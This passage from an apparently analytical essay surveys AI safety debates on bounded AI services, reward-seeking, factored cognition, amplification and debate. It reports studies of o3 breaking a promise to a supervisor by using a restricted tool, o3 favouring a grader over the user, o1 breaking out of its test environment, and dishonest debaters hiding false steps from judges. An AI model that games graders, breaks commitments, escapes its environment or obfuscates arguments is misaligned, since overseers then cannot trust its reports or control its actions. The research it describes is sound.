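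Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who largely shared Soares's view, answered that a system that wants whatever its prompt specifies would be very safe, but it would still want something. He said that whether people could see and control its wants was a separate question, to take up once everybody agreed that it would have them. Christiano replied that in that case the post added little to a demonstration that language models could already pursue goals.

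If pursuing a goal only means continuing to work towards it despite setbacks, then long-range reasoning does require pursuing a goal, but this is not a specific objection to AI services. A series of ten calls to a service can keep working towards a cure despite setbacks, because the research team restates the aim in each call.

Shah hoped that people could read and correct the plan maker's whole plan, but if the system supplies one action at a time over ten calls, there may be no whole plan to read. An experiment that looks pointless or harmless on its own may make sense only as part of a course of action that nobody has seen. Soares therefore thought that calling such a system an oracle, meaning one that only answers questions, was too reassuring. A client could ask for the reasoning and likely next steps with each answer, but would have to trust the system to give them honestly.

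Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, later reviewed the post and thought the link was correct but not new. He noted that AI safety researchers and investors both observe that language models don't try hard at long-term goals, though only the investors regret it. But he listed three ways people might still avoid disaster. A system could want its project to succeed but care more about acting with integrity, as people can. Its developers could shape its goal so that deceiving or resisting people never looked like a good way to reach it. Or people could refuse to build systems that pursue long-term goals on their own. The services model relies mainly on the last of these, and Byrnes, like Branwen, expects economic pressure against it.

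### The strong service and the weak one

Soares's four answers lead to the same dilemma that Ngo posed for Drexler: strong services are hard to make safe, and weak ones are hard to combine. In the example of the ten experiments, separate services can order the materials, run the laboratory equipment and keep the records without much judgement. But something has to work out what an unexpected result means and which experiment should follow. If no service can do that, the project stalls at the first unexpected result. If one does it well, the project's success depends on that service, and making sure it can be trusted is nearly the whole problem of aligning an AI with what people want.

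Ngo's version of the argument depends on a prediction about how well divided systems will compete, while Soares treats the need for an agent as close to a logical necessity. Soares's version assumes that the reasoning that matters cannot be divided. If several services could each make part of the judgement about an unexpected result, and the parts combined well, no single service would have to be powerful enough to be dangerous alone. Experiments are needed to find out whether such judgements can be divided this way.

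The dilemma also depends on the assumption that a powerful reasoner must be hard to trust. There would be much less to align in a system that reasons very well about one question and has no aim beyond it. Bengio hopes to train such a system. Most developers instead train theirs by rewarding results, so it matters what aims that training produces.

### What reward training has produced

Soares expected AI systems' success at long tasks to increase together with their wanting. Their success has increased greatly, and by late 2026 they were regularly completing programming jobs that would take a skilled person a full day. They recover from failed tests and missing files, so wanting in the behaviourist sense has increased too, almost by definition.

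*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the larger claim that AIs become more driven as training makes them more effective. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. This shows a system finding an unexpected way past an obstacle, which is worrying if the obstacle is a security barrier. But the testers had given o1 its task, and the incident is not evidence that o1 had an aim that lasted beyond that task.

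The 2023 discussion produced no agreed way to look for such an aim. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI would write novels at least as good, in blind comparisons, as half of those in a typical American bookshop. If that happened, he was 85% confident that a system about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. Another participant objected that measuring how tool-like a system is would take substantial scientific progress.

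Greenblatt's reassurance, however, applied to agents that get most of their ability from imitating people and from programs that people design. He said it would no longer hold if most of their ability came from reinforcement learning, and companies have since greatly expanded that kind of training. Christiano expected a system that earns high reward in many different situations to end up wanting reward, or something that reliably accompanies it. He thought this would come with general competence and depend little on how long the tasks were.

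Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested something close to Christiano's prediction in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). They define reward-seeking as the extent to which a model's beliefs about its grader's preferences cause its behaviour. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs. A model that serves its users and one that serves the grader behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users want, so the researchers had to make the grader's preferences conflict with the users'.

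They took two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents, written like news articles, textbooks and academic papers. One copy learned that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in the Python language, while another authority prefers ordinary loops. The other copy learned the reverse. The authority could be users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, European Union law. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks and calculated

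$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $\text{rate}_f$ is how often the code has feature $f$, such as a list comprehension. The brackets show which feature the copy believes the grader ($G$) and the other authority ($D$) prefer. If the first copy writes comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. We compare two copies because a single copy that started writing comprehensions might just have read a lot about them, or have inferred that users like them too.

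The team applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during reinforcement learning for capabilities and before any safety training. The gap tended to widen as training went on. When the conflict was between two authorities other than the grader, the gap stayed small and changed much less.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, also describes a test of honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it could not finish the task without it. An early version of o3 broke its promise 40% of the time if the documents had taught it that graders reward finishing the task, and 24% if they had taught it that graders reward honesty. For a late version the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

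These results fit Christiano's prediction well, but they weaken his reassurance that a client can choose a system's goals by changing the prompt. In one example, which the researchers picked for its clarity, a user asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model detected the conflict and returned 4. The results also give some support to Soares's claim that a system may pursue something other than what people ask for. They give less support to his claim about long tasks, since the experiment compared amounts of training and did not vary task length.

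The evidence has other limits. The tested versions had not received OpenAI's safety training, which might have reduced the effect. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as varying with the situation, so a model might show it on programming tasks but not in ordinary conversation. Their definition also covers both models that value approval for its own sake and models that seek it to protect some other aim, and only the second kind would resemble the agent that Soares fears. In December 2026, vigji's *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. It did not find the effect. This does not refute the result for o3, but it suggests that reinforcement learning does not always have this effect.

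Researchers have begun to explain why training might encourage reward-seeking when nobody intends it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes the frequency of a trait. Leaving out any change in the trait itself during copying, it is

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w}$$

where $z$ records the trait, $w$ is success, and a bar marks an average. Suppose a model attempts a task 100 times and reasons about its grader in 20 of them. Those 20 attempts succeed 60% of the time and the other 80 succeed 40% of the time, which makes 12 and 32 successes. If training reinforces attempts in proportion to their success, reasoning about the grader goes from 20% of attempts to 12 out of 44, or 27%, in one round, although nobody rewarded it directly. In a simple simulation in the study, traits that went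 along with reward spread and traits that went against it declined.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, provides a general framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a toy mathematical model. Working out what the grader rewards helps in every environment, so it gets more practice than a trick that works in only one. In the toy model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate by the end if training is varied enough.

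Broad knowledge need not give a model goals, but varied reward training might, and a developer who wanted a model to plan research, weigh strategies and combine fields would have good reason to train it on many kinds of tasks. The link between varied reward training and goals is so far a prediction, supported by toy models and by the trend in o3. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several motives that training could favour about equally, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. Developers can also use "inoculation prompting", telling a model during training that exploiting the grader is allowed, so that exploiting it does not teach the model to disobey.

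Reward-seeking only partly fits the definition of a persistent goal. No client supplies the aim, and it can recur across tasks, but each time it concerns only the grade for the current task, so achieving it doesn't depend on later events. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, also from Redwood Research, argues that separate runs of a reward-seeking model generally share no common goal, and that many such models would be satisfied with something easy to provide. Redwood considers them more likely to arise than AIs that hide a long-term plan, and easier to defend against. It still expects vastly superhuman ones to pose an enormous risk of people losing control.

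For the services discussed here, the more immediate problem is the quality and honesty of the work. It may take years to learn whether a strategy or research plan is good, so training can usually reward only how good it looks to a grader. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeking model with a flawed grader pursues what looks correct over what is correct. Such a model could finish on time, stay within its budget, carry nothing over to the next task, and still leave out an objection that would have lowered its score.

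## Can a judgement that draws on many fields be divided into small tasks?

The dilemma about strong and weak services arises only if the reasoning cannot be divided. According to the factored cognition hypothesis, people can break sophisticated reasoning into many small, mostly independent tasks and still get a good answer.

*Factored Cognition*, by the non-profit Ought, explains the idea with a thought experiment. A person with 15 minutes and a computer can look up facts and weigh some considerations, but cannot learn enough of an unfamiliar branch of physics to answer a question about it. The person then gets 100 assistants. Each is a copy of the person and also has 15 minutes, but works so fast that the answers arrive at once. Each of them has 100 assistants of their own, and so on. Two layers of assistants put about 2,500 hours of work into the question, which is more than a year of full-time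 labour. Three layers put in about 250,000 hours, or 126 working years. Nobody works for longer than 15 minutes, and almost none of the assistants know the original question.

Drexler's argument requires a weaker claim than this hypothesis. His services can run for hours and draw on a whole discipline, so he could be right about services even if 15-minute helpers fail. But if the hypothesis is true, strategy and research planning can be divided into short calls, each with a time limit.

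### Christiano's amplification scheme

Paul Christiano based an approach to AI safety on this hypothesis because he wanted to train AI systems on tasks that nobody can grade, such as choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. A model that copies human judgements of such designs will inherit their faults, and a developer who waits to see which design works better gets one example every ten years. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed grading such tasks by combining answers to easier questions.

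A person receives a question, puts several helpful sub-questions to the current version of the model, one at a time, and then writes an overall answer. The developers train the model to produce that answer directly. At first the model answers at random, so it learns to answer only the questions the person can answer unaided. The person can then use it as an assistant on slightly harder questions, and the model learns to answer those too. If all goes well, the final model approximates an enormous team of copies of the person.

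For the transit system, the person might ask which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. The question about cost leads to further questions about construction, maintenance and disruption to the streets. Combining the answers requires value judgements, such as how to weigh costs now against costs in thirty years. Nobody writes these values down, but the model should learn them from how the person combines the answers.

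The scheme can work even if dividing a task improves the answers only slightly. If ten copies of the model together do 10% better than one, their joint answers can still train the next version. The copies can also work one after another, so the task need not run in parallel. Christiano and his co-authors acknowledge that solving the parts of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient than considering it whole. But they expect that the trained model may consider it whole, since it learns the answers and not the steps that led to them.

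Amplification therefore divides tasks to train a model, which can then answer the entire question in one call. A collection of services divides the work on every job, so each time it has to compete with a single system that does the whole job. Evidence that dividing a task helps a little would support Christiano's scheme, but it wouldn't show that Drexler's services can match a single broad system.

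### Beliefs that bear on one another

The philosopher Jerry Fodor made the classic case against dividing general judgement in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He thought that some parts of the mind, such as vision, are modules, which do one job using a limited stock of information. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, even to somebody who has just measured them, because the knowledge that they are equal does not reach the visual system.

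Fodor argued that people form beliefs differently, because any fact may turn out to bear on any other. In principle, he remarked, botany constrains astronomy, if somebody can think of a connection. Astronomers have since found one. Tree rings from the year 774 contain a spike in radioactive carbon that probably came from an extreme solar storm. The support for a belief also depends on everything else a person believes, as when scientists prefer the theory that makes the rest of their knowledge simpler. A module with a fixed stock of information can't draw on whatever fact turns out to be relevant, or judge a belief against all the person's other beliefs. Fodor concluded that the more a mental process draws on everything a person knows, the less anybody understands it.

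Fodor's argument concerns access to information and has little bearing on the length of a task. A helper with 15 minutes and a good library could look up tree rings, but would first have to guess that they matter, which is the difficult part. A broad language model is better placed to make that guess because a single network is trained on both botany and astronomy. The argument is therefore a good reason not to build a strategist out of specialists who know only their own subjects, but it does not rule out giving a short task to a system trained on all of them.

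Ngo met a similar difficulty while writing *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*. For most of the writing, he had to keep in mind a general impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed from conversations and essays. The impression drew on much of his background knowledge and changed as he wrote. He could not see how several services would share such an impression, or how a service that held it would work with another that wrote the essay. He thought this was probably an argument against amplification too, though a weaker one, because amplification allows intermediate layers that no human could follow, as long as people can do the tasks at the bottom.

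### Could helpers who live one day invent new mathematics?

In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky turned this doubt into a challenge. He asked how any number of helpers, working in sequence, could invent Hessian-free optimisation if each lived for one day, started out knowing only arithmetic, and was clever enough to understand algebra by the evening.

This method trains neural networks using the Hessian, a table describing how the slope of a network's error changes as its parameters change. For a network with a million parameters, the table has a trillion entries, so the method never writes it out and calculates only its effect on one direction at a time. Yudkowsky chose this example because no everyday metaphor explains it well enough for somebody to build with it. An inventor needs to understand calculus, and none of the helpers lives long enough to learn it.

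Yudkowsky thought the group could succeed only if its members mechanically followed rules that together formed a thinking machine none of them understood. He compared them to the man in John Searle's Chinese Room, who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding a word. Even if every helper meant well, none could tell whether the group was using its discovery for good or evil. The year of one-hour calls raised the same worry about bounded services.

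Christiano replied that when harmless parts combine to produce harmful behaviour, the cause is some process in the system that searches hard for the wrong thing. He hoped to combine weak helpers without introducing such a process. He proposed to test by experiment what these groups could do, and expected them to manage things that seemed to him harder than Hessian-free optimisation.

In a later discussion he argued that calculus was a poor example of indivisible knowledge, because people can divide anything they can write down formally among helpers, with one holding a definition and another a lemma. Intuition lets a mathematician quickly reach a conclusion that would take a very long time by formal steps, but in amplification the slow process only has to train a faster one. Helpers could replace a flash of insight by generating many candidate ideas and checking each. He conceded that a search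 this powerful might find an idea that fools the checkers.

Another participant doubted that scientists could pass on their work so easily. A scientist with a week to live might spend all of it learning what earlier scientists had found and add nothing. Christiano again proposed spreading the knowledge among many helpers, though he said it was an open question whether that would work.

Wei Dai gave an example of a skill that people cannot divide, and Christiano accepted it. Somebody who has read many French and English sentences can translate between the languages without being able to explain how, but only if they see whole sentences. If no helper sees a whole sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough rounds of division the helpers may know no French and be able to suggest only a dictionary. Christiano was willing to lose such skills as long as the group kept a general ability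 to learn, so that it could use the available texts to work out a good way of translating. Nobody has shown that short-lived helpers have that ability.

### Who draws the boundaries?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objected in 2022 based on his experience in companies. He agreed that people divide many problems well, as in assembly lines and markets. But he argued that a scheme that keeps dividing problems until they are small fails if even one sub-problem along the way can't be divided without missing something crucial. He thinks good coordination and good interfaces between the parts of a job are scarce, which is why organisations full of capable and well-meaning people still perform badly.

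Wentworth gave the example of a business owner and a lawyer drafting a contract. The owner knows what the business needs, and the lawyer knows the law. People have had centuries and plenty of money to perfect this collaboration, but he still expected an owner who knew contract law to write a much better contract than the pair would. Much of what the lawyer needs to know is something the owner would never think to mention.

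An engineer who joined the discussion described the same problem in the design of complicated devices. Ten people can design something better than any of them could alone, but they have to explain things to each other constantly until their understanding largely overlaps. Sometimes the best fix for a laser problem is to change the software, and only somebody who understands both will notice. He expected the project to collapse if 100 people, each with a tenth of the time, replaced the ten.

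On this view, dividing a hard task mostly moves the difficulty to whoever decides how to divide it. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who led Ought, made a similar point in 2018. He argued that a tree of small questions and answers can run any algorithm, so if it fails to solve a problem, the helpers could not come up with the right algorithm in short steps. His remedy was to treat the division itself as a question. The tree would begin by asking how to approach the problem, and could first ask how to answer that question. This works if people can divide the question of approach, which may be the hardest question in strategy or research.

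Wei Dai, though sceptical of amplification himself, doubted that Wentworth could infer so much from companies. Economists attribute many of firms' inefficiencies to their members' conflicting interests, and copies of one helper would have the same interests. Firms also have to use good coordinators sparingly, whereas a developer can copy one cheaply. Wentworth answered that he had met plenty of coordination problems in start-ups of about 20 people, where nearly everybody wanted the company to succeed. Even honest colleagues need to find out how much of a burden a request puts on somebody else, or which of them made the mistake. He also feared that in a very large tree, persuasive messages would spread upwards whether or not they were true.

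Rohin Shah argued, and Wentworth agreed, that if every helper is a copy of one model, developers can work out an elaborate way of cooperating once and give it to all of them, while a firm has to train each employee. This advantage applies to AI services in general and is a good reason not to treat the failures of human bureaucracies as conclusive.

### How much must the parts tell each other?

The dispute is partly about how much information has to pass between tasks. Computer scientists can sometimes calculate this exactly, using a measure called communication complexity that Andrew Yao introduced in 1979. It is the smallest number of bits that two parties, each holding half of the input, must exchange in the worst case to solve a problem. Only the exchange is counted, and each party can do unlimited computing.

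Suppose a general and a diplomat advise a government that has a million options. Each has a private list that marks every option as acceptable or not. Some questions that need both advisers are easy to answer. If the government wants the total cost of one plan, the general reports the military cost, the diplomat reports the cost of compensating allies, and a clerk adds the two numbers. For costs of up to about a million pounds, each number takes 20 bits.

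Finding out whether any option is acceptable to both is much harder. With $n$ options, there are $2^n$ cases in which the diplomat accepts exactly the options that the general rejects, one for each set of options the general might accept. No option suits both in any of these cases. Suppose two of them, in which the general accepts different sets $S$ and $T$, led to the same exchange of messages. If the general had the list from one case and the diplomat had the list from the other, neither would notice anything different, so the exchange would be the same again and they would conclude that no option suits both. But some option belongs to only one of $S$ and $T$, so in one of the two mixed cases both advisers accept it and their conclusion is wrong.

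A reliable method therefore needs a different exchange for each of the $2^n$ cases. Exchanges of at most $k$ bits can distinguish at most $2^k$ cases, so

$$k \ge \log_2 2^n = n$$

and a million options require at least a million bits. No cleverer division of the work avoids this. Bala Kalyanasundaram and Georg Schnitger proved that the number still grows in proportion to $n$ if the advisers can flip coins and accept a small chance of error.

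This is a worst case, and many real cases are much easier. If each adviser accepts a tenth of the options and their opinions are unrelated, the general can name acceptable options one at a time until the diplomat agrees, which takes about ten attempts and 210 bits. Even a million bits is only 125 kilobytes, which one program can send another in a moment. But the requirement grows quickly when the options are combinations of choices. Forty yes-or-no decisions give about 1.1 trillion possible plans, and a list of which ones are acceptable would fill about 137 gigabytes. An expert may have no such list, only a skill, like the translator's, for judging one plan at a time.

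The bound exists only because two parties hold the information separately. If one reader has both lists, nobody has to send anything. The million-bit result thus makes part of Wentworth's argument precise, since it gives a problem that requires a great deal of communication only when the knowledge is divided.

### Checking an argument by following one branch

Checking an option is much easier than finding one. A judge can confirm that a named option suits both advisers by looking at only two entries. The judge cannot directly confirm a claim that no option suits both, but a rival who has seen both lists can refute a false claim by naming an option that does. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei used this asymmetry in 2018 in a proposal called debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge who could not solve the problem alone.

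In recursive debate, one system defends a claim by dividing it into sub-claims, and its opponent picks the one that looks false. The defender then divides that sub-claim, and so on until the judge can check what remains. If an argument has a million steps and each round halves what is left, 20 rounds reduce it to a single step. Every branch of a sound argument ends in a true statement, so the judge will find a false one only if the argument is flawed, and an opponent who knows where the flaw is can lead the judge to it.

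In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out how little the judge has to read. In one of their protocols, a debater, Alice, writes down the result of every step in a calculation, where each step combines two bits. Her opponent, Bob, then points to one step he claims is wrong. For a calculation of about a million steps, the judge reads 23 bits, of which 20 identify the step and three give its result and two inputs. The guarantee assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power, so that an honest Bob always finds the error.

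In 2020 Beth Barnes described how a dishonest debater could exploit the limits of real debaters by obfuscating an argument, which means hiding a false step where neither side can find it. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes. Bob can quickly show with a standard test that it is not prime, but nobody has published a fast way to find the factors of such a number on an ordinary computer. Alice divides all the numbers that might be factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains one. Bob knows she is wrong but not which range to challenge. His chance of guessing correctly ten rounds in a row is one in ten billion. A dishonest strategy memo might similarly contain one false assumption hidden among hundreds of plausible ones.

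*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by no longer requiring Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, still divides the claim, but Bob, the estimator, only gives the probability that each sub-claim is true. Alice then chooses which sub-claim to pursue, and earns a reward only if she correctly predicts whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. Suppose she has hidden one false sub-claim among five and doesn't know which. Bob rates each 80% likely. Whichever she chooses is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 0.2. If she does the same in the next round, his error shrinks to 0.04, and she earns almost nothing.

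The paper proves that Bob can do this, on average over many questions, with computing effort comparable to Alice's. But the bound on his effort contains a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of sub-claims in each round. This factor is about 33,000 for five sub-claims and over a billion for ten, so Alice must divide her argument into only a few pieces in each round.

Bob's freedom to doubt can also defeat honest arguments. If an argument has 100 steps that must all be right, a little doubt about each can make the whole argument seem almost certain to fail. An honest Alice is therefore sure of a reward only if her argument is stable, meaning that if each sub-claim has at most an $\varepsilon$ chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a $\rho\varepsilon$ chance of being wrong, for some small number $\rho$. The July 2026 version of the paper uses this definition, which replaces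 an earlier one that made the main theorem incorrect. When an honest Alice can find only an unstable argument, the protocol rejects a true claim.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces this protocol with a simpler one for the same class of problems. Bob either shows that Alice's division is too sensitive to small errors, which wins him the debate, or picks a sub-claim to pursue. The paper's example is a claim that is true if most of the relevant published papers are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice lists 66 in favour. If her conclusion is false, at most 49 really support it, so at least 17 of her 66 entries are wrong, and Bob has a better than one-in-four chance of picking a wrong one at random. Here $\rho$ is about 4. If she lists only 50, a single wrong entry overturns the majority, and Bob has to check all of them.

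The savings are large when an argument has several layers. If each claim splits into 99 sub-claims over three layers, there are 970,299 statements at the bottom. If $\rho$ is 4 in every layer, one debate catches a false argument with a probability of at least $1/4^3 = 1/64$. Three hundred debates would catch it about 99% of the time, with the judge checking one statement in each. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if verdicts are its only source of information about human judgement.

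Stability can measure how serious Fodor's problem is for a particular judgement. In the chemical plant example, the chemists, engineers, accountants and sales staff can each veto a design. If the claim that a design is acceptable depends on all four approving it, $\rho$ is 4, which is manageable. If any one of a thousand separate facts could ruin the design, $\rho$ is 1,000. The number of fields matters less than the number of ways one small error could reverse the conclusion. The theory also assumes that the parties agree in advance on how to combine the answers to the sub-questions, but in strategy people often disagree about this.

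Debate divides only the checking of a judgement. Somebody still has to produce the plan, and Alice has to understand it well enough to defend every branch. A judge with little time could in principle supervise a system that considers far more information than the judge does, but the system would still have to consider all of that information itself.

### Seeing everything is not a goal

If some judgements can't be divided, one component has to take in all the relevant information at once, but it doesn't need a lasting goal to do that. Translation is Wei Dai's example of an indivisible skill, and it is also Drexler's standard example of a bounded service. Similarly, a model could read the general's list and the diplomat's list in a single call, name an option that suits both, and stop.

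Yudkowsky's helpers fail because one day is too short to learn calculus. A helper that already knew calculus from its training, or had a month to learn it, might succeed, and neither change would give it an aim of its own. On a long project where understanding builds up gradually, the component may also need persistent state, because written notes can lose much of what a researcher understands. Someone else could still decide what the project is for, even if the component remembers its earlier work.

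Concentrating knowledge in one component reduces safety. A component that has all the information is likely to find ways of misleading the people who check its work, which a component given one small question would never come across. It also leaves no record of smaller answers for those people to inspect unless its developers require one. Work that cannot be divided can therefore meet the conditions for a bounded service but lack much of the protection that Christiano hoped to get from small tasks.

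## What have experiments on dividing up tasks found?

Christiano hoped to settle the argument about factored cognition by experiment. The first trials, between 2018 and 2020, used people. Starting in 2025, researchers ran far larger trials with language models, often comparing a team of models with a single model.

A divided task can go wrong in two ways. A helper may have a fact that never reaches whoever needs it, which is a failure to share. Or one person or model may have all the facts and still draw the wrong conclusion, which is a failure to combine. Better communication rules can prevent failures to share. Failures to combine are a bigger problem for bounded services, because preventing them takes a more capable central component, which may be harder to trust.

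### Trials with people

*Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes a project connected with Ought in which 103 volunteer programmers tried to solve mathematical puzzles in relay in the autumn of 2018. Each programmer spent ten minutes on a puzzle, left notes and code in shared documents, and handed over to somebody who had seen none of the earlier work. The puzzles came from the website Project Euler, which checks answers automatically. One of the simpler ones asks how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Most of the puzzles would have taken one person working alone between 20 and 90 minutes. The players started 40 puzzles and solved four.

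The longest chain had 41 players. One line of their code handled the first digit of a number wrongly, and the mistake remained to the end because ten minutes was too short to understand the program and find the fault. Another participant recalled spending a whole turn reading a ten-page document of earlier attempts. This player made the most progress when somebody had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which didn't require understanding the wider puzzle.

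Goldhaber and Evans think relay is probably less efficient than working alone, though they did not compare the two rigorously. Players solved only four of the 40 puzzles, but they worked for 48 hours in all, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle, so many chains may have stopped before even a lone programmer would have finished. Goldhaber could not tell whether the puzzles, the players or the software had caused the failures. The relay was also a weak test of factored cognition because it divided the time among players, and each player faced the whole puzzle unless an earlier player had separated out a smaller task.

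After experiments on dividing up the work of producing answers, Ought tried dividing up the work of checking them. *Evaluating arguments one step at a time* (Ought, 2020) describes an experiment with film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that they were at least 90% sure was true, or at least 90% sure was false. Whether the claim was true or false, the expert then built an argument for it from sub-claims and short quotations, and a second expert picked quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. An argument passed only if every step passed.

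The analysis covers 49 arguments, 25 of them for false claims, and 2,722 judgements. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. When the arguments had two levels of about four steps each, and the researchers set the pass mark to keep false claims out, the judges accepted ten of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones. They were right 69% of the time, compared with 51% for calling every claim false. With one level, they were right 65% of the time, too small a difference to show that the second level helped. The researchers chose the pass mark after seeing the results, and two other settings they report gave 59% and 55%.

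They looked closely at the nine false claims that got through under one of these settings. One was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "rich kids" and "brats". A reader of the whole review could tell that they were older, since one was a college graduate, but the evidence was scattered across the text and the second expert could not fit it into a short quotation. The judges never saw it, so this was a failure to share. Another false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The reviewer was glad that the film had spread, but because of its artistic treatment of history. The judges saw every sub-claim but missed the gap in the logic, which is a failure to combine.

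The same setting rejected twelve true claims, half of which had only indirect evidence. For example, a reviewer might convey that a film is good by describing a series of small humiliations its heroine suffers, without a sentence that praises the film. Ought expected larger trees of arguments to handle such cases better, but did not show this in the experiment.

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), an OpenAI paper, applied a simplified form of Christiano's amplification to a much larger task, summarising whole novels. The researchers cut each book into sections, trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise each section, and had it summarise the summaries until only one remained. The model could read only 2,048 tokens (fragments of words) at a time, while the books averaged over 100,000 words. To give it context, the researchers put summaries of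 the earlier sections before each new one. People who had not read the book could judge which of two summaries of a section was better. Without the division, each judgement would have required reading the whole book, which would have cost more than 50 times as much.

Readers then rated summaries of the 40 most popular books of 2020, according to Goodreads. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored six out of seven and over 15% scored five, marks that some human summaries also received. But on average the model's summaries were clearly worse than the human ones. They often read like a list of events, and scored lower than the summaries at any single stage because mistakes built up from one stage to the next.

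Some of these mistakes came from dividing the task. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the main character for her hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Adding more context could fix that example. Wu and colleagues were more worried about a clue in a mystery, or a resentment that builds up through small details. Each detail may be too minor to include in its chapter's summary, even though together they are what the book is about. A model that leaves one out has still summarized its chapter correctly. Many current models can read a whole novel in one call, so this task no longer needs dividing, but the same problem arises with any body of evidence too large for one call.

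### A million moves without a mistake

The most striking success from dividing up a task involves the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks need $2^{20}-1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ moves. In 2025, reasoning models working alone and without tools could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, which takes at most 63 moves, but failed completely with more. A model that gets 99% of its moves right will typically make a mistake within about a hundred moves.

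In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) gave every move to a fresh LLM call. Each call received the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. Several calls worked on the same move, and the system accepted an answer once it was $k$ votes ahead of every other, a rule the researchers call first-to-ahead-by-$k$ voting.

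It works because every extra vote of lead multiplies the odds. Suppose each call is right with probability $p$ and there is only one tempting wrong answer. If a call is right 99% of the time, the odds that a single vote is correct are 99 to 1. The odds that an answer with a lead of three is correct are $99^3$ to 1, or about 970,000 to 1. For a task of $s$ steps, the chance of getting through without any mistake is

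$$\left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}$$

With 99% accuracy per move and a required lead of three votes, the chance of solving the full puzzle is about 34%. A lead of four raises it to about 99%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task a thousand times longer needs only a few more votes per step. Voting becomes far more expensive when each call covers more moves. If one call made 1,000 moves at 99% accuracy, only about one call in 23,000 would get them all right, so there would be hardly any correct answers to vote for.

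Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model that made fewer mistakes than the model in this example, so a lead of three votes was enough. The system made every move correctly. Voting assumes that errors are independent, but these were not entirely so. The model repeatedly made mistakes on some positions, and one position took 18 rounds of voting. The team reduced the problem by discarding any answer that was too long or in the wrong format, because calls that went wrong tended to produce both.

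The researchers knew how to divide this task before they started, and they wrote the strategy into every prompt. The position of the disks contained everything a call needed to know about earlier moves. Each position also had one correct next move, so the system could count identical answers as votes. The team acknowledges that a few lines of ordinary code can also solve the puzzle. They chose it to separate carrying out a plan from inventing one, which they call insight, and they tested only whether the system could carry out the plan.

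Strategy and research lack these advantages. Two good strategy memos will not match word for word, so somebody has to judge whether they give the same advice. If most calls make the same plausible but false assumption about an adversary, voting will select it. In the simple case with only one possible wrong answer, requiring a larger lead makes the result worse when $p$ is below 0.5.

Meyerson and colleagues began to study insight in a smaller experiment, in which some calls proposed ways of splitting a problem in two and others voted on the proposals. The method showed promise on multiplying large numbers, a problem people have known for centuries how to divide. The researchers leave open whether there are important problems that can't be divided this way, or whose division would take too much computing to find. They expect that if many problems can be divided, safety will improve too, because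 developers can restrict what each call sees and check what it does.

### Which tasks gain from a team

Most real work is less orderly than a puzzle, and a team spends part of its effort on communication. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on six kinds of task in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. Papers in this field call every running copy of a model an "agent", but the copies in these tests received a task, worked on it for a limited number of rounds and stopped, so they were closer to services.

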